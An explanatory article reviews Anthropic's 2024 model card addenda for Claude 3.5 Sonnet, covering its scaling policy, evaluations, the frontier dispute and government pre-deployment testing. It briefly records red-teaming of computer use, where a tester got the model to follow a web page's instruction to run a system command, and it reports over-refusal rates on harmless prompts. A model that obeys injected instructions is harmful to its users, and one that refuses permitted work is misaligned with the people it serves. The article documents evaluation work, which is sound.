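# How outsiders received Anthropic's 2024 model card addenda for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

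## What did Anthropic publish about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024?

In 2024 the AI company Anthropic released two large language models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one on 20 June (the June model) and an upgraded one on 22 October (the October model). Anthropic documented each in a short addendum to the model card for its Claude 3 family. A model card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Safety writers, forum commenters and outside evaluators later argued over the releases, the evidence in the addenda and the shared name.

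### The card and its two addenda

Anthropic announced three Claude 3 models in March 2024: Opus, the most capable; Haiku, the fastest and cheapest; and Sonnet, in between. Anthropic's model card for all three, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), covers intended and prohibited uses, training data, security and test results. Two notes on its front page, dated 20 June and 22 October, record the addenda. Anthropic later called such documents system cards, as in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

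Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published in June, is eight pages long. The first five pages cover benchmark results and comparisons by human raters, the sixth covers safety, and the last two list references. Anthropic introduced the model as better, faster and cheaper than Claude 3 Opus, until then its most capable model. It said it was providing an addendum instead of a new card because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family".

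Anthropic's October document, *Model Card Addendum*, covers the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its 14 pages comprise ten of main text, two of worked examples and two of references. The safety section is on pages 7 to 10. Anthropic gave no reason for the addendum format this time and described both models as new members of the Claude 3 family.

Neither addendum has a section on training data or the training process, so a reader could not tell what the "evolution" consisted of. In October, Anthropic gave April 2024 as the knowledge cutoff of both Claude 3.5 Sonnet models, the date at which their training data ends. That is eight months later than the August 2023 cutoff of the original Claude 3 models.

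Most of the new material in October concerned computer use, the updated model's ability to operate a computer from screenshots by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic measured it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in web and desktop applications. The model completed 14.9% of the tasks when allowed 15 steps each, and 22% when Anthropic improved the prompt and allowed 50 steps. People complete about 72% of the tasks.

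### The policy behind the safety pages

Both addenda base their safety conclusions on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safety tests and safeguards to how capable the company's models are. A different version was in force at each release. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023 and was still in force for the June release. A rewritten version took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before the October release. That version has since been replaced, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.

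Version 1.0 of the policy deals with catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities but does not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's example was a model that can provide bioweapon-related information that a search engine can't, but too unreliably to be useful in practice.

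A model could reach ASL-3 in two ways. It could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow, or it could show early signs of replicating itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Anthropic had to protect such a model much more strongly, including with security that non-state attackers would be unlikely to defeat to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Expert testers also had to try, and fail, to use the deployed system for catastrophic harm. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if its models needed these measures before they were ready.

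Anthropic committed to testing for the next safety level after every fourfold increase in effective compute. In version 1.0, this is roughly the amount of computation it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in technique. For example, if a better method achieves with 10 units of computation what the old method achieved only with 30, the resulting model has an effective compute of 30. Anthropic also committed to testing every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and from better tools.

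Anthropic aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. A model just below the warning level could then grow at most fourfold in effective compute before the next round of tests, which would bring it to 4/6, or two-thirds, of the danger level. This is why Anthropic could treat a release below the fourfold mark as safe without a full round of tests. The reasoning depends on the sixfold margin, but Anthropic admitted on its policy updates page in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and had relied there on observation and rough predictions.

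Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the rewrite, keeps the factor of four and changes much around it. A model now needs a comprehensive assessment only if it is "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. Either of two conditions is enough:

- The model shows a rise of four times or more in effective compute on automated tests in risk-relevant areas.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation have accumulated. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Anthropic counts these gains by the calendar because it has no metric for them.

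The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy, can also call for an assessment. No further testing is necessary below that threshold. Anthropic also redefined effective compute. A K-fold increase now means an improvement in a pretrained model's performance equal to what multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K would produce. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

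From 15 October, the rewrite also narrowed the term "ASL", which had covered both models and safeguards, to safeguards alone. Anthropic stated in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that all its models were then operating under ASL-2 standards.

In both versions, Anthropic committed to publishing model cards for "significant new models" as one of its ASL-2 measures. The 2024 glossary has no entry for "significant", and Anthropic did not discuss in either addendum whether the new models qualified.

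### The argument for ASL-2 in June

Anthropic wrote that the June model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but fell short of the fourfold threshold in effective compute, so its policy did not require the full evaluation protocol it had already run on Opus. Anthropic did not give a figure for the model's effective compute. It also did not mention the three-month schedule, although a May 2024 post, *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, describes re-testing the company's most capable model every three months alongside the fourfold rule. In October, Anthropic reported that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended.

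Anthropic tested the June model anyway, because it said it still had much to learn about evaluations and that regular practice would improve its methods for later, more capable models. It also cited its voluntary White House, G7 and Seoul summit commitments to test models before any major release.

The tests covered three areas. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic ran automated tests of knowledge and measured how much the model improved non-experts' performance on related tasks. For cyberattack skills, it used security exercises called capture-the-flag challenges to test whether the model could discover vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. For autonomy, it checked whether the model could write code of a software engineer's quality that passed a fixed set of tests.

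Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" for each area beforehand, as conservative signs that a model was approaching ASL-3. If a model crossed one, the company planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, evaluation leads and outside experts to decide whether the model needed more intensive tests or stronger protections. Crossing a threshold would not have directly changed the model's classification. Anthropic published neither the thresholds nor the model's scores against them.

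A model trained to decline dangerous requests can look less capable in such tests than it is. To account for this, Anthropic measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, and found that refusals substantially reduced its usefulness for clearly harmful queries. Anthropic also used internal techniques, which it did not describe, to get answers without refusals and estimate how a version trained only to be helpful would have performed.

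Only the estimate is relevant to the safety level. Anthropic had written in version 1.0 that ASL-3 describes a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, because someone who stole the model could almost certainly fine-tune away its safeguards for less than 1% of the cost of training it. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model belongs in ASL-3. In the addendum, Anthropic conceded that the estimate might be too low, since a model with safety training may hedge even when it answers.

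In its October review of the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It did not say which models were affected, and it judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated their capabilities to be low.

In the three-sentence results section of the June addendum, Anthropic reported that the model was more capable than Opus in risk-relevant areas, that the increase was consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied, and that the model had not exceeded the safety thresholds. Anthropic classified the model as ASL-2, which the company took to mean that it did not pose a risk of catastrophic harm.

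### The argument in October

Anthropic's reasoning in October was similar. It wrote that the new models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" of its policy, but that it remained committed to regular testing. It cited the 15 October version of the policy, in which the corresponding step is the comprehensive assessment. It did not specify which of the two conditions it had checked or which earlier model it had used as the baseline, so readers cannot reconstruct the decision from the addendum.

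Anthropic again tested for CBRN risks, cyberattack skills and autonomy. It added new baselines and manual red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) to the CBRN work, and its capture-the-flag challenges covered reverse engineering, cryptography, and web and network security. It reported stronger elicitation than for previous releases but did not describe the methods. It did not discuss the problem of refusals again, and it left out the preset thresholds of concern. Leaving out the thresholds fits the rewritten policy, under which a comprehensive assessment requires an affirmative case that a model is far enough from danger instead of a pass on prespecified tests.

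Computer use needed an argument of its own, because it might have opened routes to harm that the existing tests would miss. Anthropic concluded that it did not, at this level of ability, and called its reasoning preliminary:

- On CBRN weapons, operating a computer adds little to extreme risk unless the model also does well on tests of knowledge and skill.
- On cyberattacks, the ability might help novices run scripts, but Anthropic believed that people who depend on that kind of help probably lack the other knowledge an extreme threat would require.
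- On autonomy, the worrying precursor is software engineering, which Anthropic already tested and which does not seem to depend on reading a screen.

Of these points, the one about cyberattacks is the most open to criticism because it is based on a belief about attackers rather than a measurement of the model.

Anthropic found the October model stronger in all three areas and judged that it "does not require ASL-3 safeguards at this time". The wording follows the new policy, which applies safety levels to safeguards. Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 protections, as it had the June model. The results section covers only the October model. Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Haiku had undergone extensive safety evaluations but gave no separate finding on its catastrophic risk.

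The October addendum covered everyday misuse at much greater length than the June one. Anthropic's red team tested fourteen policy areas in six languages and found overall harm rates similar to the June model's, but slightly lower. It also identified ways computer use could be abused, such as creating accounts in bulk and getting around age checks, but considered none of them imminent. Anthropic advised users to run the feature on a dedicated virtual machine with limited access to sensitive data, as a precaution against prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds the model instructions meant to change its behaviour.

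The refusal results in the same document are more mixed. On toxic prompts from Wildchat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the June model correctly refused 96.4% and the October model 89.2%. Wrong refusals of harmless Wildchat prompts fell from 11.0% to 5.3%, but on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose excessive caution, they rose from 1.7% to 4.3%. Anthropic published these numbers without comment. The lower refusal rate on toxic prompts does not contradict the red team's finding, because a model can answer a toxic prompt harmlessly, but the addendum does not analyze whether the October model did.

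### Outside testers and timeline

Anthropic named outside testers in both addenda. Before the June release, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested a near-final version of the model and shared its results with the US AISI. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, did what Anthropic called an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. In October, the two institutes jointly tested the new model before its release, and METR assessed it independently.

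Neither addendum includes the testers' findings. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on the October model four weeks after its release, and METR's *Evaluation reports* lists two reports on models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's report on the June model came out more than four months after the model itself, when Anthropic had already released the October upgrade.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
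| March 2024 | Anthropic announces Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku |
| May 2024 | Anthropic publishes its RSP evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic releases the June model and adds the first addendum to the Claude 3 card |
| 15 October 2024 | The rewritten RSP takes effect |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic releases the October model and adds the second addendum, which also covers Claude 3.5 Haiku |
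| 30 October 2024 | METR publishes its report on the June model |
| 19 November 2024 | The US and UK institutes publish their joint report on the October model |
| 31 January 2025 | METR publishes a report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 |

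## Did Claude 3.5 Sonnet break a promise not to advance the frontier?

On the day Anthropic released the June model, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, raised an old complaint that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had left an investor with the impression that the company was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The frontier is the highest level of capability that publicly available models have reached. Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic might not consider itself bound by such a commitment, and that its position might be reasonable. He was disappointed that the company had not clarified its commitments, even after the same confusion over Claude 3 three months earlier.

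The complaint depends on whether the new model advanced the frontier at all, and on what Anthropic had told people it would do.

### The June model and GPT-4o

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, the main rival to the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's June addendum lists scores that can be compared for the two models on eleven benchmarks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led on eight. The table shows six of the eleven, including all three on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet trailed.

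| Benchmark | Subject | June model | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.4% | 53.6% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval | Python coding | 92.0% | 90.2% | 84.9% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 67.7% | 63.8% | 50.5% |
| MMLU, no worked examples | General reasoning | 88.3% | 88.7% | 85.7% |
| MMMU | Questions about images | 68.3% | 69.1% | 59.4% |
| MATH | Mathematical problems | 71.1% | 76.6% | 60.1% |

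Anthropic wrote that the model set "new performance standards" on GPQA, MMLU and HumanEval. The MMLU claim is the weakest of the three. The model's best MMLU score, 90.4%, came from a test with five worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic had no GPT-4o score for that set-up. In the only set-up where Anthropic had scores for both models, GPT-4o was slightly ahead.

A later comparison by an outside research organisation also favours the June model. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives it 130 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 128 for GPT-4o and 126 for Claude 3 Opus. It ranked first of the 60 models in the index at its release. Epoch AI also lists scores on the hardest MATH problems, where the June model is level with GPT-4o or just ahead, at 52% to 51%.

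The June model did advance the frontier, though not by much and not in every subject. Its lead over GPT-4o on the index is the same size as GPT-4o's lead over Opus. Nobody can settle whether that counts as a "meaningful" advance, because Anthropic never published a definition.

### The October model and o1

The comparison was harder by October because OpenAI had released the first of its o1 models, which do a lot of computation before they answer, in September. Anthropic left them out of the tables in its October addendum. It said in a footnote that their long computation time made them fundamentally different from typical models, so comparing performance was difficult and outside the scope of the document. In the text, it claimed the best results on several tests only among models of the same class.

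The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* (2024), noticed that o1 was missing from the table. He agreed that including it would have been unfair in some ways, but pointed out that o1 did far better than every model listed on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The October model solved 16.0% of the AIME problems and GPT-4o solved 9.3%. Anthropic took GPT-4o's score from OpenAI's own publication on o1, so it had access to o1's results.

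Anthropic did not apply the exclusion consistently, since it left o1 out where Claude was behind but mentioned it where Claude was ahead. In its launch announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic reported that the October model scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software engineering tasks, higher than any other publicly available model, "including reasoning models like OpenAI o1-preview". If computation time makes models difficult to compare on mathematics, it should also make them difficult to compare on software engineering.

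Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* ranks the October model third of 80 at its release, with an index score of 133. It lists an OpenAI model from 12 September, the day the first o1 models came out, at 135. The OpenAI model scored higher on the hardest MATH problems (89% to 57%) and on GPQA (62% to 55%), but the October model scored higher on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark (52% to 33%). On this evidence, the October model advanced the frontier in coding but not in general ability.

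### Computer use

Computer use is the clearest case of Anthropic going first. Anthropic described the October model as the first frontier model to offer the ability in public beta. Using only screenshots, the model scored 14.9% on OSWorld, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. The difference is probably real, since Anthropic's published 95% confidence interval starts at 11.3%.

Mowshowitz found the idea of giving an AI access to a computer both exciting and terrifying, and thought it "weird for Anthropic to be the ones doing it first". One user he quoted joked that two years earlier Anthropic had wanted to stop AI from destroying the world, and now it was giving an AI unfettered access to a computer. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, reported that on the first day his team had found a serious vulnerability that let an attacker steal a key used to log in to other machines. Another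 tester showed the model visiting a web page and following an instruction there to run a system command.

Ladish was concerned because he could see a clear path from the feature to smarter-than-human agents with access to everyone on the internet. He did not argue that Anthropic should have held the feature back.

Anthropic said it released computer use while it was still error-prone to get early feedback from developers. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic also argued that it was better to introduce the feature while the worst outcomes were still fairly mild, and to learn from it what later models would make possible. Mowshowitz thought this was reasonable. He wrote that a sufficiently advanced model was always going to be able to use a computer, and that many people refuse to believe an AI can do something until they see it happen.

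This is a good argument for releasing computer use early if someone else was going to release it soon anyway. It is weaker if Anthropic's release made rivals hurry, and it does not rebut the claim that Anthropic moved first. One early user, who spent eight hours with the new model, guessed that competition and money were among the reasons for the release.

### What had Amodei told people?

The strongest evidence for a promise is testimony about private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had led him to understand that Anthropic was committed to not meaningfully advancing the frontier with a launch. Moskovitz had spoken to Amodei directly and, as an investor, had good reason to pay attention to the company's plans. But his original statement is no longer online and survives in other people's quotations. A commenter asked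 whether the conversation took place before or after Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023, but nobody in the discussion supplied a date.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a more detailed account. He had talked to Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He came away believing that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only "second-best models" and would wait for someone else to raise the level of publicly available models before catching up. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fit this policy, since Claude 2 was still substantially weaker than GPT-4.

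The two accounts support each other, but they describe different commitments. Gwern's version would have barred Anthropic from releasing the June model until a rival had something better. Moskovitz's version rules out only "meaningfully" advancing the frontier, which leaves room for a small lead. Both men were reporting what they had understood, and neither produced anything in writing from Amodei.

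The public statements are weaker still. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, had said the company wanted to avoid making things worse by advancing capabilities or feeding a race. In a podcast interview, Amodei said that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations', and that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". In another, in 2023, he said Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT.

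Anthropic also put something close to this in writing in a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety. The company said it generally did not publish capabilities work because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This is the best evidence that the policy Gwern described was real at the time, because Anthropic had acted on it at some commercial cost. But the statement describes what the company had done and wanted, and makes no promise about future models.

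There is evidence on the other side too. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, recalled that before he joined he never had the impression that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. He had understood its strategy as advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work and thinking carefully about when to release models. In April 2023 the press reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. In the same pitch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

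Some critics thought the pitch and the assurances to Moskovitz could not both be honest. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company can build a large lead in private and release only what it needs to match its main competitor, which would be enough to discourage newcomers. His critics found it hard to believe that anyone would raise billions of dollars on a plan never to sell a better product than the market leader.

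### The dispute over Claude 3

These accounts came out in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks, and that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Critics replied that the company was misleading people either way, since either Opus led the field and Anthropic had gone back on what it had implied, or Opus did not and the marketing was wrong.

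There was some evidence for the second possibility. Anthropic's headline table mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was by then a year old. A GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 beat Opus on every benchmark where both had scores, though these did not include GPQA, where Opus looked strongest. Anthropic's defenders could therefore easily answer in March that, whatever the company had promised, it had barely advanced the frontier, if at all.

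That answer no longer worked in June. Mowshowitz had treated it as an open question whether Opus advanced the frontier, but he wrote that there was "no doubt" that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

When Mowshowitz looked into the alleged promise, he found that Anthropic's employees were by then giving a consistent account. They were sorry about the impression people had formed, but said the company had never promised to stay behind the frontier. They said it had considered its effect on the frontier and had held back the first Claude for that reason. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had made clear that it would try to avoid advancing the frontier and saw doing so as a downside, but had made no hard promise. To his knowledge, it had broken no hard commitment, but it had shown itself willing to give an impression of its intentions and then do something else.

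Another commenter had asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said it did not, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This answer is second-hand, but it is the most direct one anyone reported. It establishes that Anthropic had no such policy by June 2024, and it undercuts those who had defended Claude 3 by saying it was no real advance.

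One explanation fits most of this evidence. Until about the end of 2022, Anthropic intended to stay near the frontier without pushing it, and Amodei described that intention in terms that sounded firmer than he meant or than the company could keep to. After ChatGPT, the competition and Anthropic's strategy both changed, but Anthropic did not tell the people who had relied on the old strategy. A commenter proposed roughly this timeline during the Claude 3 dispute. It remains a guess, because Anthropic has not published its own account.

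### Do the defences answer the complaint?

Anthropic's defenders pointed first to the RSP, under which the company judges each model by how much harm it could do, regardless of what rivals have released. In the policy's first version, Anthropic explicitly refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for releasing one of its own. A company following this rule could release a model that beat its competitors if it was safe enough, but might have to hold back one that only matched them. The commenter who had questioned Anthropic thought the approach was coherent but wasn't certain it was the best one.

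This is a convincing description of how Anthropic made decisions in 2024 but a poor answer to Stein-Perlman. Gwern had formed his understanding a year before the policy existed, and Anthropic did not say in it that an earlier intention had lapsed. One critic had read the policy as limiting how Anthropic would scale while staying at or behind the frontier, and the text is consistent with that reading. Gwern was more forgiving and concluded that he should have read the policy more carefully.

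A second defence was that the release did no harm, because OpenAI and Google were already moving as fast as they could. Mowshowitz thought it implausible that Anthropic's releases had no effect on the race, but found it reasonably plausible that the effect was small, especially as the number of competitors grew. A release would most likely speed up rivals by taking their customers. During the Claude 3 dispute, one researcher who expected to switch from ChatGPT to Claude pointed out that even a slightly better model could take business from OpenAI, and that managers there might then tell staff to move faster. Others feared that OpenAI would spend less time on safety tests if its lead shrank. Nobody in these discussions had evidence from inside OpenAI, so the size of the effect is unknown.

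The complaint about candour would stand even if the release had no effect on the AI race. People had given Anthropic money, labour and goodwill partly because they believed it would not race. Gwern, who had sometimes shared ideas with the company, said during the Claude 3 dispute that he would probably stop doing so for a while.

Some commenters thought the belief had been naive from the start, because hardly any commercial company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep such a promise. One of them inferred that Amodei had probably never made the promise and that people had exaggerated the story as they repeated it. Repetition may explain how the idea spread, but not the accounts of Moskovitz and Gwern, who both described their own conversations with him. Others replied to the charge of naivety that the promise had seemed more credible before ChatGPT, when far less money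 was at stake.

### The dispute since 2024

Raemon, a longtime forum writer on AI safety, returned to the argument in 2025. He described raising Moskovitz's account with several Anthropic employees at a social event. Some employees had told him that avoiding the frontier was never an explicit commitment, and may only have been the company's working priority a couple of years earlier. The group agreed that it was odd and dropped the subject, which Raemon later regretted. He set out a range of explanations, from listeners reading too much into Amodei's words to outright lying. He argued that even careless wording would be serious from someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and advised Anthropic's staff to be more sceptical of Amodei's other reassurances.

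When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September and called it the best coding model in the world, another commenter reposted Raemon's account and complained that Anthropic's employees had not replied to it. Remmelt Ellen, who argued the same year that Anthropic had sped up AI development from its founding, was less critical on this point. He listed computer use among the abilities Anthropic released before OpenAI did, but he did not consider any of them a major advance, and he granted that one could argue the company had kept to its original commitments.

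In 2026 Anthropic weakened the policy its defenders had relied on. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary on the third version of the RSP, describes the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if another company has done so first. This doesn't affect whether the 2024 releases followed the rules of their time, but it left anyone who had accepted the RSP as a replacement for the older understanding with a weaker commitment than they had been offered.

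Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders joined more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies in asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. The signatories asked for a way to slow the whole industry, whereas Moskovitz and Gwern had understood that Anthropic would hold back on its own.

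## Did the addenda give outsiders enough to judge the safety claims?

In June, Anthropic wrote that its model had stayed below the safety thresholds, but it published neither the thresholds nor the scores. In October, it reported the risk results only in words, writing that the new model did better on knowledge and skills related to CBRN weapons, on certain types of hacking challenge, and on software engineering. Readers could learn from this that the model had improved, but not how close it was to needing ASL-3 safeguards.

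The closest thing to a published risk score is the result of an internal coding evaluation, which Anthropic described as similar to its June autonomy test. The evaluation gives the model an open-source codebase and a plain-language request for a bug fix or a new feature. The model usually has to edit three or four files, and it succeeds only if its code passes every test in the codebase, none of which it can see. The June model solved 64% of the problems, and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%. Without the threshold, outsiders could not tell whether a score like 64% was close to the danger level.

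Anthropic referred readers to its May 2024 report on Opus for the full evaluation protocol. That report could explain only part of the June model's testing, because Anthropic had since refined its threat models and designed new evaluations.

### How readers reacted in June

Criticism of the June addendum's length was fairly mild. Stein-Perlman called it a "mini model card" and focused more on what it implied about outside testing. He inferred that UK AISI had only "maximally shallow access", meaning that it could query the model but not remove its safety training or filters. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and he noted that it had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. He contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

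If he was right, the problem is serious, because testers who can't get past a model's refusals may miss dangerous abilities that users, with more time and better techniques, later find. But he based his claim on what Anthropic didn't say, and the addendum neither confirms nor contradicts it.

Mowshowitz thought UK AISI's involvement was very good news, especially since Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had said such testing was difficult to arrange. He was less happy with the document, writing that Google's report on Gemini 1.5 had given readers "a lot more information" and that Anthropic had missed an opportunity to set a better example. He doubted there was any actual safety problem.

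A forum commenter complained that Anthropic had reported only capability measures, and not, for example, how often the model made things up or how easily users could jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its safety training). After someone pointed out the refusal results, the commenter withdrew that part of the complaint but still wanted more such measures, displayed more prominently. The addendum also reports that human raters preferred the June model to Opus 66% of the time on honesty and 52% on harmlessness.

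The commenter's remaining point also applies to the October addendum. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the new models to resist prompt injection and had built internal test sets of such attacks, but it did not report how often the attacks succeeded. That number would have been useful to customers for computer use, where a web page can carry an attack.

### Was the trigger for a full evaluation too high?

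Readers also questioned whether Anthropic should have been required to run its full evaluation protocol. The October addendum's scores on the internal coding evaluation and the public SWE-bench Verified test show how much the models had improved since Opus, which had been through the full protocol.

| Model | Internal coding evaluation | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 22.2% |
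| June model | 64% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74% | 40.6% |
| October model | 78% | 49.0% |

In June, a commenter argued that the threshold of a fourfold increase in effective compute might be too high if a model could nearly double its score on a good test of agentic work without crossing it. The commenter thought the test was relevant to whether a model could replicate and adapt on its own, and that a jump that size should probably require an evaluation. By October the score was more than double Opus's, and Anthropic again reported that the full protocol had not been triggered.

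The commenter also made a more modest proposal, that Anthropic predict each model's results on dangerous-capability tests and promise to revisit both its prediction method and its threshold if a model scored at least 10% higher than predicted. This is the better proposal, because an unexpected jump would be evidence that effective compute was a poor guide to risk. A big jump in coding is not alarming in itself if Anthropic expected it and set the threshold with it in mind. The commenter allowed that Anthropic might have done so, but Anthropic did not say in the addendum whether it had predicted the 64%.

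Another commenter thought the problem lay in how developers measure compute. For a fixed amount of training compute, a model does best with roughly 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of training data per parameter. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text than that, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The commenter suspected that the June model was of this kind, since it cost less to use than Opus, and gave an example with three models, where N stands for any number of parameters:

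| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N | 20N | 120N² | Baseline |
| Second | N/3 | 180N | 360N² | About the same as the first |
| Third | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² | Higher |

Each model uses three times the compute of the one before, so neither step reaches the fourfold threshold for a full evaluation. But the third model uses nine times the compute of the first, and the whole gain in ability comes in the last step. A company could therefore increase compute ninefold without having to run a full evaluation.

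Someone replied that the example counts raw compute, whereas the policy counts effective compute, which corrects for choices such as the ratio of text to parameters. The first two models perform about equally, so they have the same effective compute. The third has nine times as much as either, so the trigger works.

The first commenter wasn't sure that anyone used the term that way. Researchers also calculate effective compute by working out how much compute a better design saves when each design is trained optimally, then multiplying the raw compute by that factor. Under this method, the second model still counts as having three times the effective compute of the first, and the loophole remains. The person who replied admitted they hadn't seen a detailed description of Anthropic's method.

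Anthropic's October policy supports the reply, because it defines effective compute by a pretrained model's performance. The example has another weakness, because under that policy Anthropic compares a new model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment. If Anthropic had skipped the second model's assessment, it would compare the third with the first, and the third would cross the threshold.

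The original complaint about coding still applies. A measure based on the pretrained model can miss abilities added by later training, which the October policy covers only through its six-month rule. Whether that rule applied could depend on the baseline, because the October release came four months after the June release but more than seven months after the launch of Opus. Anthropic did not name a baseline or explain how it had measured effective compute.

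Anthropic tested both models in all three risk areas anyway, so the argument mattered less in practice than it might seem. Readers could not tell what the full protocol would have added to those tests.

### What the US and UK institutes found

Outside testing was the main alternative to Anthropic's own account. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises their joint evaluation of the October model in biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests during a limited period of access and shared their findings with Anthropic before the release. They compared the October model with the June model, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1.

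For most of the practical tasks, the institutes ran each model as an agent. The model received a goal and software tools, then repeatedly proposed an action and saw the result until it finished or ran out of steps. Staff first used a separate set of tasks to find and fix problems with the prompts and tools. They tuned the agents mainly for the two Claude models, to reduce the risk of underestimating the October model. This makes the October model's lead over the OpenAI models harder to interpret, especially where the lead is small.

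| Test | October model | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| UK: 29 hacking tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% |
| UK: 14 hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| US: improving machine-learning models, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

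Several of these differences are tiny. In the hacking tests, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. The gap between 36% and 29% on 14 tasks is therefore one task, and so is the gap between 32.5% and 35% on 40 tasks. On the US challenges, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

The limits of the model's hacking ability are clearer. The model failed every UK task rated practitioner level or above, though there were only three. None of the four models solved any US challenge that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. UK testers also gave the model hints on some tasks it had failed, to see how much human help it needed. On the hardest of these, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses, but even with hints it showed no sign of being able to complete the central step.

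In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared the answers with those of PhD-level experts. With software tools for some of the questions, the October model was:

- clearly worse than the experts at planning DNA cloning, at understanding laboratory protocols and at reading scientific figures
- about as good at reading tables
- slightly better at working with DNA and protein sequences

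The tools made a large difference on sequences but no clear difference on cloning. A test without tools would have placed the model below the experts on sequences, which shows why elicitation matters.

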